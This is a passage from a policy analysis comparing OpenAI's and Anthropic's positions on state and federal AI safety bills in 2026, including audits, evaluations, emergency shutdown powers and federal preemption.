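The repair view can't explain OpenAI's support for SB 3444, because legislators don't appear to have amended the bill before the company backed it. In early April, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) was a referral to a subcommittee on 18 February. The accommodation view and the watering-down claim both predict that OpenAI and Anthropic would support the bill, because it would have left them better off than having no law, but Anthropic did not support it.

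If the entry-barrier claim were right, large developers would want a liability shield that smaller rivals couldn't get. This bill's shield had no revenue threshold, so it would have protected small frontier developers too. Under the shared-rules view, large developers would oppose the shield because the threat of damages discourages rivals from cutting corners. Anthropic's opposition fits this view and its 2024 proposal that developers share liability for catastrophes.

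Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that for highly dangerous activities the law typically ignores whether the company was at fault, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low". On 22 May, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that another AI safety bill, without a shield in its main provisions, was sent back under the same rule that day. This suggests that the reason was a routine deadline rather than a decision about liability.

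The bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up only a small chance of legal protection by opposing it. OpenAI's support is more informative, because a company that cared only about its image would have stayed quiet rather than risk bad publicity.

### Audits in Illinois

Both companies endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits like those that legislators had removed from SB 53. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement was introduced*, the bill began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, so its original text can't be used to judge how the AI provisions changed. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first AI text on 11 May 2026 and a revised one eight days later.

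The table compares the first and second versions, both titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

| Provision | 11 May | 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Start of audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor | Must follow best practices | Must also have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer |
| Findings | Any non-compliance the auditor identifies | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
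| Access | Unredacted materials as needed | Same, but the developer can restrict copying and note-taking |
| State's copy of the report | Redacted only where federal law requires it | Developer may also redact trade secrets and security information |
| What federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | The whole act, if the federal rules also require independent audits |

The new rules on auditors strengthened the audits, because the original text would have let a developer hire a firm it partly owned. The delay, the extra redactions and the new standard for findings weakened them. Under that standard, an auditor who found that a developer had skipped a minor test might not have to mention it.

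Another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 21 May, deleted sentences excusing a model's original developer from responsibility for versions that unrelated companies had modified. Not every change favoured the industry, since trade associations had asked for similar protection in California. The Senate passed the bill the same day, after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*.

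Capitol News Illinois reported that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audits. It is unclear who asked for which change. But the outlet reported that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill throughout. If so, they had been willing to accept earlier audits and fuller disclosure to the state.

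The Senate passed the bill 52–5 and the House passed it 110–0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027, but its duties on frameworks and audits start a year later. The maximum penalty is $3 million.

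NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and other trade groups opposed the bill. In California, trade associations had argued that there were almost no qualified AI auditors. Daniel Didech, a state representative, said Illinois legislators had looked into this and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work. It will become clearer in 2028 whether these firms can judge the technical parts of a safety framework.

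If the watering-down claim were right, companies would have got the audits removed. They did not, although the delay and the redactions partly fit the claim. The entry-barrier claim also fits the evidence poorly, because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the repair view were right, support would have grown as legislators fixed the bill, but such growth is hard to detect if both companies supported the bill from the start.

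The other two explanations both fit. A company that wants shared rules should like audits, because they make the state more likely to catch a rival breaking its own framework. But a company settling for the mildest available law could also endorse a popular bill that mostly copied laws it already followed. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that legislators were following New York and California at the urging of industry lobbyists. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI welcoming the three laws as the start of "a de facto national framework".

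Transformer inferred from the endorsements that the companies didn't expect compliance to be a heavy burden. This is probably right, which makes SB 315 a poor test of how much burden either company would accept.

### Evaluations in Massachusetts

A Massachusetts proposal would require more than the Illinois law, and the companies disagreed again. The state Senate put it in S.3178, an economic development bill. According to a Senate fact sheet of 16 July (EIN Presswire, *Fact Sheet & Highlights*), the bill would require safety frameworks and set up a commission to consider whether developers should have to hire outside auditors. The Senate passed the bill on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). By then it required outside checks, so senators apparently added that requirement during the floor debate.

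*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes an annual audit similar to the one in Illinois and an independent evaluation, at least every 120 days, of whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The evaluators would not have to rely on the developer's own guidelines, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass the audit and still get a bad evaluation. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to halt development.

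Fernandez called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, said that inconsistent state laws would cause confusion without making anyone safer, and that other states should follow Illinois. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators feared. Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

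| Explanation | Prediction | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Objects to specific defects and would accept a corrected version | Untested, since it praised the proposal | Partly fits: it objected to delays and inconsistency |
| Accommodation | Prefers the milder Illinois law | Does not fit | Fits |
| Watering down | Tries to remove or soften the evaluations | Does not fit | Fits, if the evaluations would protect the public |
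| Entry barriers | Supports the evaluations if they cost rivals more | Possible | Does not fit |
| Shared rules | Supports evaluations that bind every large developer | Fits | Does not fit |

OpenAI's argument about delays deserves some weight, because a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them. But a review every 120 days does not necessarily stop a developer from releasing a model between reviews. Any delay would have to come from the work the reviews require, or from a company's reluctance to release a model before seeing the findings. That reluctance might be a benefit of the proposal if the model is dangerous.

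Anthropic's support is especially interesting because legislators had just made the bill stricter. Anthropic was also the exception among three large developers, so an explanation has to show why it differed from both Google and OpenAI.

The proposal's prospects were uncertain. *Sen. Edwards Votes in Favor of Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing* (Revere Journal, 2026) reported that S.3178 would go to a conference committee, where negotiators from both houses try to agree on one text. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explained that new rules let legislators vote on the result after 31 July. On 20 August, the House and Governor Maura Healey still had to approve the AI section, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026).

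Healey's own version of the bill had no AI safeguards, and she wanted to attract AI companies. In September, she called for federal regulation, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026), but this doesn't show whether she would accept a state law in the meantime. It is unclear whether negotiators had kept the evaluations in the bill as of December 2026.

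### Two plans for stopping a dangerous model

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued order N-9-26, which gave California's agencies until 16 November to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. The order imposed no new duties on developers. Anthropic replied on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. The Russian technology site iXBT compared their replies in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*.

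Anthropic proposed letting the Attorney General ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's release, internal use, or further development if an independent check had confirmed a risk of catastrophic damage. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. It pointed out that no single shutdown mechanism works for every system. Depending on the danger, a developer might need to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its access to tools, or suspend a service.

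The plans overlap, since Anthropic also wanted "circuit breakers" that could stop a single agent, a customer's access or a whole model, and OpenAI also supported independent technical evaluation. They differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI's plan seems to leave the first decision to the developer, who may not recognise the danger or may not want to. Under Anthropic's plan, a court could overrule the developer, but courts are slow, and an agent breaking into another company's network may need to be stopped within minutes. The plans would work better together, because a court order has no effect if nobody can carry it out.

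Both companies had changed their positions since 2024. Anthropic had complained about the injunctions in SB 1047, and OpenAI had opposed the whole bill, which required developers to be able to shut a model down. Anthropic's new proposal is narrower than those injunctions because it depends on an independent finding of catastrophic risk. Anthropic had also said that prescriptive rules might make more sense after two to three years, and its proposal came within that period. The repair view predicts this kind of change, in which a company accepts a power once legislators can design it better.

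The accommodation view predicts that each company would offer the mildest measure likely to satisfy Newsom, whose agencies were already preparing recommendations. The watering-down claim predicts that the companies would try to keep making the decisions themselves. OpenAI's plan fits both predictions better than Anthropic's, which would let the state halt Anthropic's own work. The shared-rules view predicts that the companies would support duties that someone else can enforce against every developer. Anthropic's plan fits that prediction better than OpenAI's.

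According to iXBT, OpenAI acknowledged that a developer can't always switch off copies of an open model that run on other people's computers, and said that each company's duties should depend on what it controls. This doesn't fit the entry-barrier claim, which predicts that OpenAI would ask for a shutdown duty that developers of open models couldn't meet.

The companies also disagreed about the details of outside checks. Anthropic wanted the state to run a common fund that pays evaluators, whereas Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. A common fund would give evaluators less reason to please the company they assess. OpenAI wanted annual audits, plus technical evaluations when serious risks appear during training, testing or internal use.

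OpenAI's approach would avoid the fixed schedule it had objected to in Massachusetts. But it requires someone to decide when a serious risk has appeared, and a developer making that decision would have a reason not to look closely for risks.

### Other reasons for the split

The companies may also have had other reasons to disagree. For example, required evaluations would cost less for a company that already gives outsiders access to its models. Researchers could test whether this contributed to the disagreement by comparing how often each company had commissioned outside evaluations before July 2026, and how much access the evaluators had. If Anthropic already met most of the requirements in the Massachusetts proposal, its support would be weaker evidence that it is willing to accept new costs.

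Anthropic may also have taken its positions on SB 3444 and the Massachusetts proposal for the sake of its image. It presents itself as a careful developer, and supporting a strict bill that its rivals oppose helps it stand out. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic would suggest a specific power for a court to suspend its models, since a vaguer proposal would probably have earned similar publicity at less risk.

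The release schedule is the only one of these reasons that either company gave publicly. OpenAI said the Massachusetts evaluations would delay its cybersecurity models. If that was its main concern, we would expect it to accept evaluations that don't delay releases, and its October letter is some evidence that it would. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI proposed a specific change to the Massachusetts text and supported the bill once legislators made it.

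Fear of lawsuits could also explain OpenAI's positions on both bills. SB 3444 would have protected it from claims after a catastrophe. Published evaluations could expose it to more claims, because a developer that releases a model after an independent warning is easier to portray as reckless. But OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits, which produce public reports, and later supported technical evaluations. It hasn't given lawsuits as a reason, so this explanation is a guess.

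### What a low-cost endorsement shows

Endorsing a strict bill costs a company little if the endorsement is unlikely to change the outcome. The expected cost is the increase in the bill's chance of passing, multiplied by what the law would cost the company. Suppose a law would cost a developer $20 million, and its endorsement raises the chance of passage from 30% to 32%. The expected cost is 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000, and the good publicity could easily be worth more than that. If the endorsement raised the chance to 50%, the expected cost would be $4 million.

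A company risks little by endorsing a bill if the company has little influence, or if the bill is almost certain to pass or fail anyway. An uncertain outcome therefore doesn't by itself make an endorsement low-risk.

A company's endorsement of a bill is only weak evidence of its motives when it has little to lose by endorsing. Suppose a company that sincerely wants strict rules would endorse a bill 90% of the time, however much it had to lose. A company that only wants good publicity might do so 60% of the time when it has little to lose and 10% of the time when it has a lot to lose. If an observer starts out thinking the two motives equally likely, an endorsement should raise their confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to 60% in the first case and to 90% in the second.

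Anthropic's endorsement probably helped the Massachusetts bill, though nobody has measured how much. The House and Governor Healey were undecided, and Healey was trying to attract AI companies, so it was useful for supporters to be able to say that a leading developer would accept the evaluations. Whether or not the bill passes, the endorsement also makes it harder for Anthropic to object to similar evaluations in other states, because legislators there can quote it.

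Anthropic could provide better evidence that its endorsement is sincere by telling the negotiators in writing that it would support the evaluations without further amendment. It could also pay for evaluations every 120 days and publish the results without waiting for a law. Declining to do so wouldn't prove that the endorsement was insincere, since a company that wants shared rules may be unwilling to bear the cost alone.

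## State endorsements and the campaign for an overriding federal law

Congress can override state AI laws, including every one that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed. Some people are suspicious of the endorsements because a company could back mild state laws, then ask Congress to adopt similar rules nationally and cancel anything stricter. Others think each state law raises the minimum that Congress has to match.

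How a federal law affects state protections depends on the kind of preemption. Ceiling preemption stops states from going further than the federal law, while floor preemption sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. Suppose a federal law provides 40 units of protection, and the laws of three states provide 60, 20 and 0. Under a ceiling, all three states end up with 40, so the first loses a third of its protection. Under a floor, they end up with 60, 40 and 40.

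If a federal ceiling on state regulation cancelled a strict law on frontier models, people in every state would lose some protection. A safety framework or an audit covers a model wherever people use it, so residents of states with no such law already benefit when California makes a developer publish its framework.

### From a moratorium to a floor

The 2025 attempts to preempt state AI laws offered no safety rules in return. Senator Ted Cruz proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for 10 years and taking federal funding from those that enforced them anyway (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for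 Three Years* (2026).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost funding can still pressure a state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements.

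On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) noted that these duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

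Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft didn't distinguish this from preempting them. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawmakers expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against other state laws.

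The sponsors then split up the draft and put its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill's preemption was narrower than the June draft's but had no expiry date.

| Measure | State laws it would override | Federal safety duties in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for 10 years | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatens states with lawsuits and lost funding | None |
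| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models, for three years | Frameworks, incident reports and audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to stop a model |
| Trahan's proposal, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the bill | A revised FRONTIER Act |

### What the FRONTIER Act would replace

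The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of developer. Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed evaluator.

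The evaluator judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer has followed them. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluator reports at least every six months.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter in several ways than the state laws it would override. SB 53 doesn't require audits, and it requires a report on a loss of control only if somebody is hurt or killed. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Like SB 53, it caps most fines at $1 million, but it counts each day of a violation separately, so a developer that went 30 days without a framework could owe $30 million.

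States would mainly lose the power to go further than the federal rules. Under the bill, no state may "adopt or enforce" rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt existing laws. The evaluations proposed in Massachusetts would also fall within the preempted areas. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules.

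A state might still be able to ban the release of dangerous models, as New York's legislature tried to do in June 2025. The preemption clause covers rules about disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting, but it doesn't clearly cover a release ban.

### Where the companies stood

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against it, which angered White House officials. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't support preemption unconditionally. But the moratorium offered no federal standard, so Anthropic's opposition doesn't show how strong a standard it would require.

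In June 2026, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal legislation. The company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

OpenAI has preferred federal rules since at least 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. On 9 September 2026, the day Lehane announced OpenAI's support for SB 813, Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI was therefore asking Congress not only to preempt state laws but to replace them with binding rules. But a company can sincerely want a mandatory standard and still want it to be mild. OpenAI had already described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the start of a de facto national framework, and it opposed the stricter Massachusetts evaluations.

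Google sided with OpenAI on Massachusetts, and Meta has paid for campaigns against AI regulation, but neither fact shows what the company thought of a particular federal bill. The technology industry welcomed the December 2025 order, according to Broadband Breakfast, though some companies may not have. It is unclear what OpenAI, Google and Meta told Congress about the June draft or the FRONTIER Act.

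In September, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If he was right, they still disagree mostly about preemption and the power to stop a model.

The industry's public argument for preemption is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast reported that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the association's own assumptions. The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, very few of which were about frontier safety. The estimate is therefore of little use for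 working out what a developer would save if Congress overrode laws like SB 53.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act, which had been before the House for almost three months. The table compares the two, relying mainly on CNA and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026) for Anthropic's draft.

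| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Size of the risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same |
| Source of the risk | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |
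| Internal use of a model | The Secretary can stop it | The judge can stop it |
| Evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the Commerce Department |
| Who pays evaluators | The developer hires them, under federal conflict-of-interest rules | The developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Evaluator's deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
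| State laws overridden | Disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting | The same three areas, and apparently state orders to suspend a model |

Both bills limit who else in the federal government can stop a model. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bars every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model, although the company said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

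The draft may cover some companies that the FRONTIER Act exempts from its framework and audit duties. Anthropic's June framework, on which the draft is based, would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A startup developing such models that spent $2 billion a year on research and sold nothing would be covered, but it wouldn't count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

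### Acting first or asking a judge

The biggest difference is in how quickly the government could stop a model and how easily it could abuse that power.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order as soon as he makes a preliminary finding of imminent risk. He doesn't have to warn the developer if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the Secretary decides the outcome, and the courts can't review the order itself until he has made it final. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it.

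This is fast, but a hostile administration could still take a company's main product off the market for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year, so an order that stopped all of them for 45 days would cost it about $8 billion. A real order would probably cost less because it would cover particular models.

Anthropic has reason to worry about how the federal government uses its power over AI companies. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. In June, export controls forced the company to withdraw two models, which customers couldn't use again until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. LawAI, a legal think tank, called the lack of due process in the June case a serious problem that Congress should fix.

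Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought that even people who take safety seriously might sensibly limit the emergency power if they don't trust the executive branch with it. Zvi Mowshowitz collected Bullock's comments, along with other people's, in a blog post (thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

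Nathan Calvin, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and is now general counsel at the safety group Encode, was much more critical. He said the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to its finding and would also have to consider the harm to the developer. Calvin thought the draft would leave people less protected than existing law does.

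Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (thezvi) answered that workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that AI risks are larger and harder to reverse. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first, with a quick court challenge afterwards.

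The FRONTIER Act lets the government act immediately but delays judicial review, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to a judge first. An emergency order that took effect at once but lapsed unless a judge approved it within, say, a week seems better than either, because it would limit both the danger of acting too late and the danger of acting without review.

### Evaluators without licences

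Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that the draft's two main weaknesses were the high bar for blocking a model and the lack of any standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock also criticised the lack of licences. He argued that if developers choose and pay their evaluators, evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. He granted that Anthropic might choose good evaluators, but asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do so.

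His question is a problem for the view that Anthropic wants shared rules to ease competitive pressure. A developer that wants its rivals to be careful should care a great deal about who checks them, because if a rival can hire a lenient evaluator, an honest developer pays for serious checks and gets little assurance that the rival is being careful.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. The Commerce Department must find that an evaluator is independent of the industry and has adequate methods, and must revoke the licence of an evaluator that doesn't follow its own plan. But developers would still choose among the licensed evaluators. The bill also protects evaluators from lawsuits after a catastrophe unless they engaged in wilful misconduct, so a careless evaluator would mainly risk losing its licence.

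Anthropic's draft is better on some details. Bullock liked that evaluators would work with a developer continuously and have better access to information, but he thought the access clause had constitutional problems.

### Anthropic's state and federal positions

The draft is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic was telling the states.

- On 15 October, the day before Politico published the draft, Anthropic suggested that California's Attorney General should be able to ask a court to suspend a dangerous model. Calvin read the federal draft as an attempt to stop states from enforcing exactly this kind of order.
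- In the same reply to California, Anthropic wanted a common fund to pay evaluators. Its federal draft lets each developer pay its own.
- Anthropic had praised the Massachusetts evaluations as part of the strongest AI legislation in the country. The draft would override state rules on third-party evaluation.

The draft may have been older than the other proposals. Anthropic said the draft represented the June framework, and the California reply may reflect what the company learned from the Hugging Face attack and other incidents over the summer. But Anthropic was still showing the draft to Congress in October. If it had become law, the company's more demanding state proposals would have had little effect.

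Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, accused Anthropic of breaking its own rule. Anthropic's June framework said Congress should preempt state law only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws, so by that standard it shouldn't have preempted state law.

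Mowshowitz also objected to the timing. He thought public concern about AI had grown since July and that Democrats were likely to win the House in November, so safety advocates had less reason to accept the compromise in the FRONTIER Act, let alone a weaker one. Anthropic's draft would have helped people who wanted preemption before the new Congress took office.

### The promise to revise the draft

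Cimino said that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that the draft would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and to apply their own liability law. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino wanted the new version to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

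This would remove some of the conflict with Anthropic's state positions, but it would not necessarily let a state court suspend a model, the power Calvin was most worried about. Cimino also said that some members of Congress won't vote for an AI bill unless it limits regulation somewhere, which suggests that Anthropic saw some preemption as necessary to pass a federal law.

He was more open to changing the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, which he said came from California law and probably needed to be reconsidered. Mowshowitz complained that an event like the Hugging Face attack would not meet them. Such an event would not trigger the power to block a model, but Cimino said the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The draft is stricter than SB 53 in that respect.

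The origin of the thresholds is the best evidence for the suspicion about state endorsements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, then used the law's definition of catastrophe to limit when the federal government could act. That definition mainly determines what developers have to plan for and disclose in California, but in the draft it also determines when a judge can stop a model, which is much more consequential. A state law can therefore weaken a federal law even if nobody planned it, because legislators tend to reuse wording that companies have already accepted.

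It is unclear whether Anthropic had circulated a revised text by early December. Baker Botts was still describing the original terms on 5 November.

### How state laws can strengthen a federal one

Hashim had argued in May that opponents of regulation were weakening their position by delaying federal action. States were passing stronger laws in the meantime, so a federal bill had to offer more to replace them. At the time, Obernolte was offering transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state laws. After Illinois legislators passed SB 315, Hashim thought audits had become the minimum for any federal deal.

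Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had backed the California, New York and Illinois laws, told Transformer that safety advocates would reject a weak deal on preemption and that they "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

The federal proposals changed in the direction this view predicts. The 2025 moratorium contained no safety rules, the June 2026 draft included audits, and the FRONTIER Act added emergency orders and narrowed the preemption. But this doesn't prove that state laws caused the change. The June draft came out about a week after the Illinois vote but had taken months to negotiate, so its audits were probably planned before the vote. The rogue-agent incidents and the November elections could explain many of the later changes.

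Both views could be true. State laws may raise the minimum requirements for the subjects they cover, such as audits, while giving companies a convenient limit on subjects they regulate lightly, such as when the government can intervene. If so, safety advocates should care about a state bill's definitions as well as its duties, because Congress may copy both.

### The proposed floor

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would use floor preemption. She had not released the full text by 29 November.

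A federal floor would mostly defeat a plan to use mild state laws against strict ones, but only if it is clear which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires a report within 24 hours but only if someone is injured, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers incidents without injuries. The state law has the stricter deadline but covers fewer incidents. If courts compare whole laws, they have to choose one. If they compare individual clauses, a developer may have to follow both laws, the duplication companies want to avoid.

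The technology industry may therefore lose interest in a federal bill that sets a floor, which states could exceed. On 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a panel in Washington that companies wanted a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Butler told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If a company that has endorsed state laws accepts a federal floor, it probably didn't endorse them to block stricter ones, but the suspicion that it did becomes much more plausible if it demands a ceiling, which states couldn't exceed, at about the level of SB 53.

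Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again in a House with a Democratic majority. Neither Butler nor Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill, HB 286. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override most of it. If federal law instead set only a minimum standard, the federal 72-hour reporting deadline would probably replace HB 286's 15-day deadline, but Utah could still add stricter duties.

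## Whether lobbying and campaign money match public positions

Endorsing a bill requires very little of a company, so endorsements are worth comparing with what companies and their executives spend on lobbying and campaigns. If a company endorsed a bill and then funded a campaign to defeat the legislator who wrote it, the spending would be better evidence of what the company wanted than the endorsement.

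But large developers can spend millions of dollars on politics without much sacrifice. Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). That is about 17 minutes of revenue at its reported annual rate of $65 billion. How much a company spends is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than which side it supports, and outsiders often can't tell which side that is.

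### Opposition through associations

The record rarely contains all three documents needed to show that a company accepts a bill in public while its trade association opposes it: the association's letter, a membership list from the same date, and the company's own statement on the bill.

Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 53 and later bills in other states. But Google had taken no public position on SB 53 when Newsom signed it, so the association's letter opposing the bill didn't contradict anything Google had said.

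In June 2025, the AI Alliance, a group that includes universities as well as companies, wrote to New York lawmakers that the RAISE Act was "unworkable". *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, a report in The Verge, names nine of the group's members: Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle, Snowflake, Uber, AMD, Databricks and Hugging Face. Meta is the only leading frontier developer among the nine, and it wasn't one of the companies that later praised the amended act. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did praise it, are not on the list.

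The alliance also advertised against the bill in the weeks before Governor Hochul signed it. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* estimates from Meta's public ad archive that the campaign cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people, or about one cent per person. A campaign this cheap is poor evidence of how strongly the members felt. Having universities as members may have made the campaign look less like corporate lobbying.

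A company that disagrees with its trade association about a bill can easily write to the same committee to say so. If it stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether it agrees.

### Who pays for Leading the Future

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, so it can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes the PAC's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules.

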